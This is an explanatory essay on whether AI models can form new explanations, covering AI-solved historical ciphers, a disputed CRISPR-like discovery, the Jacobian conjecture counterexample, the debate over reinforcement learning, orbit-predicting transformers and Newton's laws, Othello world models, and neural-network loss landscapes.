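Live Science quotes Church as saying that there is "essentially zero chance" of a wrong key producing coherent and historically consistent text. A rough calculation supports this. If each of the 155 symbols stood for one of 26 letters, there would be 26¹⁵⁵ possible keys, or about 10²¹⁹. A random letter carries 4.7 bits of information, while a letter of ordinary French carries perhaps 1.5, because the letters around it make it partly predictable. On those figures, only about one in 10¹²⁵⁰ strings of 1,300 letters would read as French. So if wrong keys gave random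 text, there would be practically no chance that any of them produced readable French.

However, a key that is wrong about a single rare symbol still gives the right text with a few mistakes, and a symbol that occurs only once or twice leaves room for several plausible guesses. In *The Farnese letter*, Klee (2026) shows a related difficulty in a cipher of 1542, where the digits 73 can stand for *d* or, read separately, for *n* and *m*. Even someone who has the key must then work out which reading the writer intended. The coherence of the deciphered text is therefore much stronger evidence for the key as a whole than for each word.

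*Breaking the Marmont Cipher, 1809* (Church, 2026) includes a script that regenerates the deciphered text, so that others can confirm it comes from the symbols rather than from a model's ability to imitate Napoleonic prose. The solution also corrects the date printed with the only known reproduction of the letter. Church spent some evenings checking the solution and then asked Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, to verify it, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026).

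A shorter message is a better check, because the confirming evidence was not used in the letter-by-letter decoding. On 27 November 1918 a German station transmitted 170 characters in the ADFGVX cipher. The sender replaced each letter with a pair of characters from a grid, wrote the pairs out under a keyword, and sent the columns in the alphabetical order of the keyword's letters. A 19-letter keyword allows about 10¹⁷ column orders. *GPT-6 Astra Solves a WWI German Radio Cipher* (prinz, 2026) reports that the model tried TRUPPENVERSCHIEBUNG ("troop movement"), a keyword from a published history of German ciphers. This keyword produced a slightly garbled message that an English cruiser had reached Sevastopol on a date ending in 4 and that an Allied squadron would follow on the 26th.

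The model then looked up the log of HMS Canterbury, which records that the ship arrived there on 24 November and that an Allied squadron came two days later. Floridi and colleagues say a model doesn't do this kind of verification. The model also proposed a reason why the message had remained unsolved. According to the history, the Germans began using that keyword on 9 December, so codebreakers had little reason to try it on a message sent twelve days earlier. This second hypothesis is plausible, but nobody has checked it, and we still don't know why the Germans used the keyword early.

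In the 1918 case, the discovery did come from existing text. The message, the keyword and the ship's log were all on record, but nobody had connected them. Many discoveries consist of such connections, so McBride's slogan is too broad if it excludes them.

Neither solution shows an insight beyond human reach. Historians often leave ciphers alone because solving one takes more time than the contents seem worth, and Church told AFP, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that AI mostly brings "persistence". Tomokiyo said people had used AI to crack most of the ciphers on his list since mid-September. The remaining ones may stay unsolved for years because there is less relevant data to work with.

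### A new enzyme system and a dispute over credit

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists adapted for editing genes. The observations were DNA sequences, and the hypothesis was that some of them encode such a system. If the agents found it without help, they did more than the diagnostic system, which chose among diseases doctors had already named.

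Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputes how much help Claude had. CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) that Mestre called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had told The New York Times in September that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

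If Anthropic's account is right, two groups independently found the same thing in the sequences. This is common in science and wouldn't make the agents' inference less of an achievement. But people may have done the hard part by deciding what to look for, if Mestre is right about the guidance. The public record isn't enough to tell who is right, so the case is weak evidence about what models can do alone.

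It is also incomplete as a case of abduction. The agents recognised that some genes resemble CRISPR but had not explained why bacteria have them, and as of early October nobody knew what the system does. A convincing explanation would probably require laboratory experiments, whereas Church could test a key by applying it.

### Proofs, counterexamples and conjectures

AI's most famous results of 2026 are in mathematics, but a proof is weaker evidence of abduction than a cipher key is. The statement to be proved is normally given in advance, and each step follows from the ones before, so the finished proof contains no inference that could turn out to be false. Searching for a proof does involve something like abduction. A mathematician may guess that an intermediate result is true because it would make the theorem follow easily, then try to prove it. But the guess explains why a theorem would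 hold rather than explaining an observation.

To disprove a conjecture with a counterexample, a model has to produce an object that nobody has written down. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, says that a map built from polynomials has an inverse that is also built from polynomials whenever its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant. This determinant measures how the map stretches areas near each point. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has determinant 1 everywhere, and its inverse sends (x, y) to (x − y², y).

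By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Checking a proposed counterexample means calculating the determinant and then confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place, which rules out an inverse. Terence Tao notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that this one is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. Whatever chose the candidates therefore almost certainly favoured promising ones, and it could not have copied the answer, because no text contained it.

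This counterexample is the clearest evidence that a search with a language model can produce something absent from its training data, but it refutes a general claim and doesn't explain anything. A conjecture would be closer to abduction, because someone who notices a pattern in many calculated cases and proposes a law to explain it goes beyond the evidence and may be wrong. A model that regularly proposed such laws, and whose laws survived later tests, would fit Peirce's description much better than one that proved theorems people had already stated.

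### Proposing, checking and revising

In all the successful searches, a system proposes a candidate, checks it against the evidence and uses the result to choose the next one. The Marmont solution used simulated annealing, a standard method that changes a few assignments in the key, scores the new text and usually keeps the change if the score improves. Early in the search it also accepts some changes that lower the score, so it doesn't get stuck on a mediocre key that no small change would improve.

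How much such a system can achieve depends on its check. Suppose that a share p of its candidates are right, that the check always passes a right candidate and that it wrongly passes a share f of the others. Then:

p(right | passed) = p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

If one candidate in 1,000 is right and the check passes 1 per cent of the wrong ones, only 9 per cent of the candidates that pass are right. If the check passes only one in 100,000 of the wrong ones, 99 per cent of those that pass are right. A model that proposes mostly wrong candidates can therefore make reliable discoveries, given an excellent check and enough attempts. This helps explain why counterexamples and cipher keys came before an account of what the new enzymes do.

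A good check also partly answers van Fraassen's objection about the best of a bad lot. The right cipher key has to turn the message into French, so if no key on the list does, the list must be missing the right one. The diagnostic system has no check this decisive, so it can select the best candidate from a list that omits the right disease.

It is hard to say whether the model or the whole system performs the abduction, because their contributions are hard to separate. Floridi and colleagues would say that a model's need for outside help shows that the model itself performs no abduction. But MAI-DxO's panel of experts is itself a language model playing several roles. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, the same procedure raised the accuracy of various companies' models by an average of 11 percentage points, so both the procedure and the underlying model mattered. In the Marmont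 case, the model itself selected the search method and the texts for scoring the results.

It seems fairest to divide the credit by stage. In the Jacobian case, there is good evidence that the model helped generate the hypothesis, since an exact check would have been useless without promising candidates. Models and ordinary software often worked together to select among hypotheses. Mostly people, such as Tomokiyo, decided whether to accept one publicly, and people also chose most of the problems. We still say that a human codebreaker inferred the key when they divided the work in much the same way with a computer and a colleague.

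But none of these cases resembles special relativity. Lorentz's ether theory would also have passed a check that only compared predictions with measurements. Preferring Einstein's theory requires judging which explanation is better, and propose-and-check systems are weakest when they have only that judgment to rely on. One could train a model only on text from before 1905 and see whether it proposes relativity, but the model would also have to recognise that relativity was the better explanation. These cases therefore refute the general claim that models cannot go beyond what people have written, but not McBride's prediction about the rarest breakthroughs.

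### What reinforcement learning adds

McBride's argument, like most arguments that models only imitate, is about a system trained to match its data. The models that made these discoveries had also gone through post-training. In the common form of reinforcement learning for mathematics and programming, a model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training raises the probability of the answers that passed, even if people rarely write anything like them. This is the same procedure of proposing and checking, except that training revises the model's parameters instead of a single hypothesis.

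Reinforcement learning can reward an answer only if the model produces it. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and training samples 16 answers, there is a 1.6 per cent chance that at least one is right. When every answer is wrong, the model learns nothing about how to solve that problem. So reinforcement learning might create new abilities, or it might only make the model use its existing ones more often.

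Yang Yue and colleagues began a dispute about this in April 2025 with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They used a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. When each attempt succeeds independently with probability p:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 1 per cent chance of success on each attempt has a pass@1 of 1 per cent and a pass@256 of about 92 per cent. The measure is meant to show what a model can do at all, rather than what it usually does.

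The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt or a few. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and often solved more. Suppose a base model has a 5 per cent chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt, and training turns it into a model that always solves 60 of them and never solves the other 40. Pass@1 rises from 5 to 60 per cent, but pass@256 falls from nearly 100 to 60 per cent. Yue and colleagues also found that the base models already gave a fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions. They concluded that this training mostly makes existing abilities more reliable while narrowing the range of solutions.

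One objection is that bad reasoning can lead to a correct answer. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics contest, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses at a problem have a 64 per cent chance of including the right answer. Yue and colleagues had found valid reasoning among solutions to the hardest problems, but they had read only a small sample. In June 2025, Xumeng Wen and colleagues replied in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* with a stricter measure, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. By that measure, a trained model stayed ahead of its base model on two years' AIME problems, even with up to 1,024 attempts. Another language model judged the reasoning, so the result depends partly on how accurately it did so.

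Others argued that the training Yue and colleagues studied was too short. In *ProRL* (May 2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some puzzles that the original model failed to solve however many attempts it had. Training helped most on tasks where the original model had done poorly. On some mathematics benchmarks, though, success over many attempts stayed level or fell, as Yue and colleagues had reported.

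*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (September 2025), by Lifan Yuan and colleagues, reports the experiment most relevant to abduction. They taught a model a set of invented operations on strings of letters, each with a meaningless name, so the operations could not have been in its pretraining data. They then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two operations. The model improved at these and also at problems combining three or more, which it had not been trained on. Neither training on single operations nor fine-tuning on correct solutions to the two-operation problems had this effect. Reinforcement learning had apparently taught the model a general way of combining what it knew. Combining familiar parts is also one way to construct a new hypothesis, although in these problems the model had to work out the result of known operations, not find an explanation.

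Both sides may be right about different kinds of training. Reinforcement learning on problems a model can already sometimes solve mainly makes it succeed more often, while longer training on suitable combinations can produce skills the original model shows no sign of having. The distinction between old and new abilities is also less sharp than it sounds, because a base model gives every possible text some probability and so could produce any solution with unlimited attempts. If training raises the chance of a solution from one in a billion to one in ten, someone who needs that solution has little reason to care whether the ability is called old or new.

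Neither answer supports the claim that models only repeat what is common. If Yue and colleagues are right, the base models had already learned correct solutions from predicting text, though they rarely produced them. If their critics are right, post-trained models can do things that imitation did not teach them. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues found could still harm a search for new explanations. A model that concentrates on its most reliable answer is better for a user who asks one question, but a less reliable model may be better for a project that can run thousands of attempts and check every one, because the project needs varied candidates.

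## Whether a model that predicts planetary orbits has found Newton's laws

A system working on a cipher or a conjecture can check whether it has succeeded, but a network in pretraining has only its prediction error. Planetary motion is a good test of whether that is enough to produce an explanation, because astronomers could predict orbits accurately for decades before anyone could explain them. A network that predicts orbits well might therefore have found the explanation or only an accurate fit.

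### Two ways to predict an orbit

Johannes Kepler found in the early seventeenth century that each planet moves along an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and that the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Someone with enough of a planet's past positions can fit an ellipse to them and predict the next one without any concept of force.

Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of attraction:

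F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same law also applies to falling apples and tides, so it is the better explanation by Harman's criteria.

It also gives a different way to predict an orbit. If **r** is the planet's position measured from the Sun and M is the Sun's mass, the planet's acceleration is:

**a** = −GM **r** / |**r**|³

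Without gravity, the planet would repeat its last movement in every time step. Gravity bends the path by **a** multiplied by the square of the time step Δt, so for small steps:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + **a**Δt²

For example, in units where GM = 1, a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 was at (0.980, −0.199) one time step of 0.2 ago and is now at (1, 0). Repeating the last movement would take it to (1.020, 0.199). The acceleration is (−1, 0), which adds −0.04 to the first coordinate and gives (0.980, 0.199), the true position to three decimal places.

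Two exact positions are therefore enough, provided the star's mass is known. If it isn't, a third position is needed to work out how strongly the star pulls.

### An accurate predictor without a law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues used Newton's laws to simulate planets orbiting stars. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict a planet's next position, using 10 million of these solar systems written as sequences of coordinates. On new solar systems, its squared error one step ahead was about 1/6,000 of the error from predicting that the planet won't move.

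They then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force on a planet. After fine-tuning on 1 per cent of the true forces on the planets in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test, they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They took five samples of its predictions and applied symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to each. This produced five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. When a simple "oracle" predictor received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law all five times.

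All five samples came from the same fine-tuned model, so the five formulas are attempts to describe a single set of predictions. Vafa and colleagues read too much into the formulas when they write that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. If the predictions follow no simple formula, the search will find a different bad fit each time, but the model has still clearly not applied Newton's law of force.

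The comparison with the oracle is also a little unfair, because only the oracle had the planet's mass. The force depends on that mass, but an orbit doesn't reveal it, since light and heavy planets in the same place accelerate equally. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including the force at two points of every test orbit in the fine-tuning data, so the transformer only had to work out the effect of distance. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies visibly move. It did no better, and in the formula for its predictions, the force fell exponentially with distance.

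### The inductive bias probe

A planet's state determines many quantities besides force, so Vafa and colleagues wanted a more general test of whether a model had learned the states behind its data. Their inductive bias probe measures how a model extrapolates from a few examples. If the model has learned the right states, its extrapolations should depend on them.

Their simplest case is a "lattice", a row of up to five positions. A sequence of tokens starts at position 1, and each token moves right, moves left or stays put. "Right, right, left" and "stay, right" both end at position 2, so they lead to the same state. The probe has five steps:

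1. Choose the states that the model ought to track, here the positions.
2. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1, and build a small dataset of 100 labelled sequences.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model on that dataset.
4. Record its predictions for other sequences.
5. Repeat this for 100 datasets with new random labels, then compare the predictions for pairs of sequences.

The first measure, respecting state, is high if sequences in the same state get the same prediction. The second, distinguishing state, is high if sequences in different states tend to get different ones. A model needs both, since one that gives every sequence the same prediction would score perfectly on the first measure without distinguishing any states. Vafa and colleagues scaled the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

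For orbits, the state is a list of masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The labels are linear functions of these numbers, and the probe compares the model's extrapolations with the oracle's. The orbit transformer often made similar predictions for very different states, and its predictions for very similar states often differed.

Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to Othello, a game in which players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and turn over any opposing discs they trap in a line. The state is the whole board, but the models saw only lists of moves. The scores below are for transformers and LSTMs, with and without pretraining on next-token prediction:

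| Model | Lattice: respecting | Lattice: distinguishing | Othello: respecting | Othello: distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The pretrained transformer's top-ranked move was legal every time on the lattice and 99.9 per cent of the time in Othello. But pretraining on Othello did not change the transformer's score for respecting the board, and made it worse at distinguishing boards.

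The likely reason is that many different boards allow the same next moves, so they are interchangeable for predicting one move ahead, though they can allow different moves later. The Othello transformer scored 0.46 at distinguishing such boards and 0.63 at distinguishing boards with different legal moves. Shai and colleagues' small transformer distinguished states of this kind, but the Othello transformer did so only partly.

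Pretraining did teach the models something about the board. When Vafa and colleagues trained transformers to predict which colour had more discs, one trained from scratch was right 75 per cent of the time and a pretrained one 96 per cent. Arbitrary labels on 100 short openings may be too little data to reveal this knowledge.

### Reading and editing the Othello board

Earlier work on Othello reached a more favourable conclusion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the best-known experiment, in which Li and colleagues trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT to predict legal moves. They then trained small predictors, called probes, to recover the board from the model's activations. When they edited the board stored in the activations, the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board instead of the real one, so the stored board affects the model's predictions.

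This doesn't contradict the inductive bias probe's result, because a network can use a board to choose moves and still not rely on it when fine-tuned on an unrelated task. But only the fine-tuning test shows whether knowledge carries over to new problems.

Reading the board from a model's activations without editing them is weaker evidence than either. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares Othello-GPT's probes with what could be inferred from where players placed their discs, ignoring later colour changes. A linear probe that labelled squares black, white or empty was right 74.5 per cent of the time, which placement alone can explain. One that labelled them "mine", "theirs" or empty was right 98.6 per cent of the time, far more often than placement alone allows. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found that seven language models trained on the game also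 learned the board's layout.

However, a model's behavior may depend little on information that can be read out of it perfectly. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) reports on networks trained both to predict moves and to make the state of the board readable by probes. The probes always recovered the true board, but the networks' moves were consistent with it significantly less often.

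### Ellipses from long contexts, forces from short ones

In February 2026, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues proposed an explanation in *From Kepler to Newton* for why the orbit transformer had failed. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token, so at the start of training the network had no information that bin 3,500 was next to bin 3,501. When Liu and colleagues tried to read positions from the trained model's token vectors, they got an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. Such imprecise positions would make it hard for the network to calculate distances, and harder still to calculate a force that depends on them.

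The map becomes more accurate with more data and less accurate with more bins. In a simpler test on one-dimensional waves, Liu and colleagues' fitted formula implies that with twice as many bins, the map needs about 2.2 times as much data to stay equally accurate.

Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by giving the network coordinates as continuous numbers. Vafa and colleagues had also tried this and found that it worked less well than bins. Liu and colleagues traced this to small errors that build up when a model predicts from its own earlier predictions, until the predicted planet falls into the Sun or flies off to infinity. They added random noise to the past positions during training so that the network learned to cope with imperfect ones. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every training set size they tried.

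The network now predicted orbits well, but still not by Newton's method. With 100 past positions as context, linear probes recovered the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. When Liu and colleagues cut the context to two positions, the number Newton's law requires, the probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9. Context lengths between 2 and 100 gave intermediate results.

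The ellipse network predicted better over long horizons, which is the most important result for the argument from prediction. The network with 100 positions could have calculated a force from just two of them, but training led it to the ellipse, which gave lower prediction error. In this case, the training objective favoured the less explanatory solution.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to noise. Suppose each recorded position is off by 0.01, on orbits with a radius of about 1. The difference between two positions is then off by about 0.014. A forecast that repeats this difference for 50 steps will be off by about 0.7, before gravity changes the error further. Fitting an ellipse to 100 positions averages out most of the noise. The noise that Liu and colleagues added to stabilise the predictions may therefore have pushed the network further towards ellipses.

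An ellipse is a worse explanation than a force mainly because it accounts for fewer kinds of motion, but these networks only had to predict orbits. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a commentary on the work, Liu points out that people can predict the path of a thrown ball without solving Newton's equations. When a model has only one task, many internal accounts can predict equally well. Liu suggests training on more varied motion, including chaotic systems, which don't follow a fixed curve that a model could continue. That might make Newton's law the better predictor as well as the better explanation.

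### Whether fine-tuning destroys what it measures

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, dispute the original finding on other grounds. They argue that the transformer had encoded force all along and that fine-tuning erased it. They repeated the orbit experiment but kept the pretrained network fixed and trained only a linear probe on its activations. On 50 test sets unlike the training data, the forces the probe predicted had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ones. A linear probe on the raw coordinates reached only 0.45, so much of the first probe's accuracy came from what the network had computed. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05.

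They also found that fine-tuning made speed and distance, but not mass, harder to read from the network's later layers. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. Their explanation is a good objection to the test on our solar system, which has only one star. It is less convincing for the five strange formulas, since Vafa and colleagues describe fitting those to a model fine-tuned on thousands of systems with stars of different masses.

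Fine-tuning can also mislead by making a network seem to have already learned something it hadn't. In a simulation of exploding stars, Internò and colleagues' networks predicted badly, and linear probes of them had an average error of 140 per cent. Full fine-tuning cut the error to 18 per cent, apparently because it taught the networks the answer during the test.

Their own evidence for Newton's law is only approximate. The formula they extracted contains a 1/r² term plus a leftover term that depends on distance and the star's mass, and their correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of at most about 0.83. Liu and colleagues found a higher R², about 0.9, for their 100-position network and counted it as only a partial representation of force. The teams therefore disagree partly about how accurate a readout must be before it counts as finding the law. The conference version of *From Kepler to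 Newton* calls the correct law "impossible to learn" without the right inductive biases, which is too strong if an approximate law counts.

Even if Internò and colleagues are right that the network represented force, Vafa and colleagues' practical point still holds. Physicists value Newton's law because they can apply it to new problems with little data. If a few examples of force make a network lose its representation of force, the network has not been able to use the law that way.

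Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) found similar results in the latest follow-up, *Where Structure Enters a World Model*. They trained transformers on 100,000 orbits, then fine-tuned them on 25 force labels per orbit. They scored the direction of the predicted forces, with 1 for exactly right and 0 for perpendicular to the true force. The plain transformer averaged 0.34 and the best of nine variants averaged 0.54, though each variant had only one pretraining run.

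They also found that some knowledge of physics helps prediction. Training a transformer to output the planet's angular momentum as well as its next position cut the average squared error of its forecasts from 1.08 to 0.14, although the plain transformer's results varied greatly between runs. But the constancy of angular momentum restates Kepler's equal-areas rule, so this isn't evidence that knowledge of forces helps prediction. In other variants, forecasts improved while angular momentum was conserved less well, or the reverse.

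### Who chose the explanation?

Liu and colleagues' two-position network looks most like a model that discovered Newton's law, but its high score for force is less surprising than it seems. Rearranging the formula for the next position gives:

**a** ≈ (next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / Δt²

A network that retains its two inputs and predicts the next position accurately therefore contains the components of the force as a weighted sum of positions, and a linear probe can find any weighted sum. A probe could also read the strength of the force, which is better evidence because the strength is not a weighted sum of positions. But Liu and colleagues used only probes. A stronger test would copy the Othello experiment by increasing the force stored in the activations and checking whether the predicted orbit curves more sharply.

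The researchers also knew the answer before they chose the constraint. They reduced the context to two positions because Newton's law needs two. Someone who had never heard of Newton and compared networks by prediction error would have kept 100 positions and ended up with a Keplerian model. Liu and colleagues reply that their assumptions are general and contain little about the law itself. A two-position context does not imply an inverse-square law, but the constraint also depends on every planet in their data orbiting a star of the same mass. With the varied stars of Vafa and colleagues' simulations, two positions would not be enough to predict the third.

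People did the abduction by generating the hypothesis that forces matter and selecting it over the ellipse, while the network worked out the details. The probes also depended on people, since Liu and colleagues acknowledge that someone using them must know what to look for. The ideal Bayesian predictor would not have helped much either, because Newton's law and a correctly timed ellipse give the same forecasts for a single planet.

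### From orbits to language models

The orbit networks are tiny by current standards and were trained only on coordinates. Language models are trained on physics textbooks, so they only need to recognise when Newton's law applies, not rediscover it. Vafa and colleagues ran a small test of this with OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt gave a planet's position at 450 times and the strength of the force at ten of them, without identifying it as a force. The model had to predict the strength at the remaining times. Most of the predictions were poor, and none of the three models' answers led to Newton's formula.

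These models can state Newton's law when asked, so they probably failed because they did not generate the hypothesis that a force explained the numbers. But the test covered only five solar systems and used models from 2025. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa said the team was asking only whether AI has made the leap from prediction to a world model "so far," not whether it can.

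Results from small orbit networks could lead us to underestimate or overestimate larger models. If Liu is right about varied tasks, a language model's much broader training should favour laws that apply widely. But a model with far more parameters also has room for many separate rules of thumb, and its internal representations may be fractured even where its answers are correct. The orbit experiments do refute the simplest argument from prediction, that a sufficiently accurate forecast must come from the explanation a scientist would give.

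## Why gradient descent rarely gets stuck in large networks

The argument from prediction also depends on training reaching a low loss, which a bad local minimum could prevent. In the expanded edition of *Perceptrons*, their critique of neural networks, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert complained that researchers wrote as though these minima were rarely a serious problem. They expected the difficulty to grow as networks took in more variables. Sun, Li and colleagues (2020) quote these remarks in *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks*, a survey of what mathematicians have since proved.

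In practice, large networks usually fit their training data. Image classifiers can reach zero training loss even when researchers replace the labels with random ones, as Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard (2026) note in *Visualizing the Loss Landscapes of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*. Random labels contain no pattern, so easy data alone can't explain why training succeeds.

### A landscape with two parameters

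In the earlier toy network, two parameters multiply the input, and their product should be 1. With a factor of ½ to tidy the slopes, its loss is:

L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)²

The slopes are:

∂L/∂w₁ = w₂(w₁w₂ − 1)

∂L/∂w₂ = w₁(w₁w₂ − 1)

Both slopes are zero where w₁w₂ = 1 and where w₁ and w₂ are both zero, and nowhere else. The points where w₁w₂ = 1 are global minima. They form a curve with two branches, one where both parameters are positive and one where both are negative. The point where both parameters are zero is a saddle, with a loss of ½. For small t, moving from there to (t, t) lowers the loss by about t², and moving to (t, −t) raises it by about t². The landscape therefore has no bad local minima.

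Gradient descent can still end at the saddle if it starts exactly on the line w₁ = −w₂ and takes small steps. But a line has no area, so a random start will practically never lie on it. From anywhere else near zero, each step multiplies w₁ + w₂ by about 1 + η, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.1 and a start at w₁ = w₂ = 0.001, the saddle delays training, but both parameters pass 0.5 after 67 steps.

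The starting point also determines which global minimum the network reaches. With very small steps, w₁² − w₂² stays constant during training, so training that starts at (0.5, 0.5) ends at (1, 1), and training that starts at (2, 0.1) ends at about (2.06, 0.49).

### Linear networks of any depth

In 1989 Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik proved that two-layer linear networks have no bad local minima, and in 2016 Kenji Kawaguchi extended the result to any number of layers. Each layer of a linear network multiplies its input by a matrix and does nothing else. If X holds the inputs and Y the targets, the loss is:

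L = ‖Y − W_L … W₂W₁X‖²

In Sun and colleagues' version of the theorem, every local minimum is global if no input variable is a weighted sum of the other inputs and no target variable is a weighted sum of the other targets.

The proof starts from the fact that the matrices together act as a single matrix R. The rank of R, meaning the number of independent directions in its output, cannot exceed the width of the narrowest layer. Finding the best R of limited rank is a simpler problem that has no bad local minima. The proof shows that any local minimum of the layered network has the same loss as a local minimum of this simpler problem, so splitting R into layers doesn't create any bad local minima.

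But depth can make saddles much slower to escape. With three parameters and a loss of ½(w₁w₂w₃ − 1)², a small move from zero to (t, t, t) lowers the loss by only about t³. If all parameters start at 0.01 and the learning rate is 0.1, the parameters pass 0.5 after 43 steps in the two-parameter network and after nearly 1,000 in the three-parameter network.

These theorems show that multiplying parameters together doesn't necessarily create bad local minima. But a linear network of any depth can compute only what a single matrix can, so it cannot learn, for example, that a light is on when exactly one of two switches is up. Practical networks apply a non-linear function between layers, and mathematicians have proved that some of these networks have bad local minima.

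### The argument from high dimensions

In 2014 Yann Dauphin and colleagues argued that the main obstacle to training is saddle points rather than local minima. They conjectured that most local minima have a loss close to that of the global minimum. If so, a network that stalls at a high loss is probably near a saddle point, where some directions still lower the loss.

A critical point is a point where all slopes of the loss are zero. The Hessian, a table of second derivatives, describes how the loss curves around that point. Its eigenvalues give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions, as many as there are parameters. If any eigenvalue is negative, the loss falls in some direction, so the point is not a local minimum.

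A popular calculation treats the sign of each eigenvalue of the Hessian as an independent coin toss. A critical point in a landscape with n parameters would then be a local minimum with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is about 10⁻³⁰¹ for a thousand parameters. This is only a heuristic, because the eigenvalues of a matrix are not independent. For a symmetric 2 × 2 matrix drawn at random in the standard way, both eigenvalues are positive about 15 per cent of the time, not the 25 per cent that independence would imply. The Hessians of real networks also aren't random matrices. Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard report that most eigenvalues of these Hessians are close to zero, with a few large positive ones and often some negative ones.

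The odds also change with the loss. Suppose the loss is half the squared error, and let f be the network's output on one example and e its error, the output minus the target. That example contributes two terms to the Hessian:

H = ∇f ∇fᵀ + e ∇²f

The first term never curves downwards. The second can, but its size is proportional to the error. At the saddle of the two-parameter network, ∇f is zero and e is −1, so only the second term remains, and it gives curvatures of 1 and −1. At the global minima, e is zero, so the second term is zero too. The second term's dependence on the error is a better reason than the coin-tossing argument to expect downhill directions at high losses, though it doesn't guarantee them.

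Even if local minima are a tiny fraction of all critical points, gradient descent may still end in a bad one. For example, suppose a loss is the sum of ten terms, each depending on a different parameter, and each term has a good valley, an equally wide bad valley and a ridge between them. This landscape has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 critical points, of which 2¹⁰ = 1,024, or less than 2 per cent, are local minima. Gradient descent from a random start will nearly always end at one of these, but only one is global. How well it does therefore depends on how bad a typical local minimum is, which we can't learn by counting the signs of the Hessian's eigenvalues.

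In 2015, Anna Choromanska and colleagues simplified a network until its loss became a random polynomial of a kind that physicists use to study disordered magnets. They then calculated how many critical points to expect with each number of downhill directions as the network grew wider. Critical points with few or no downhill directions, including the local minima, had a loss closer to that of the global minimum than those with many. This would support Dauphin's conjecture, but the simplification removed the non-linear functions between layers, which Sun and colleagues call "somewhat unrealistic".

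Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, still describe the rarity of bad minima as a belief among researchers, not a result proved in general. They add that noise from random batches helps training escape saddles, as does momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. In the two-parameter example, a little noise would push the network off the line that leads to the saddle.

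### What wide-network theorems assume

Some theorems cover non-linear networks, but they require very wide layers. A layer's width is its number of neurons, each of which applies a non-linear function to a weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose there are n training examples and at least n neurons in the last layer before the output. If the n lists of neuron outputs, one for each example, are linearly independent, some choice of output weights fits all n targets exactly, just as n independent linear equations in at least n unknowns have a solution. Moving the output weights in a straight line towards that solution never raises the squared error, so the network can reach a global minimum from such a point without going uphill.

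Sun and colleagues give a theorem of this kind for fully connected networks of any depth. If the last hidden layer has at least n neurons and a few mild conditions hold, the landscape has no bad basins, which are valleys enclosed on every side with a floor above the global minimum. Bad local minima may still exist on flat plateaus, but a level path leads from each plateau to lower ground. With n − 1 neurons, a bad basin is possible.

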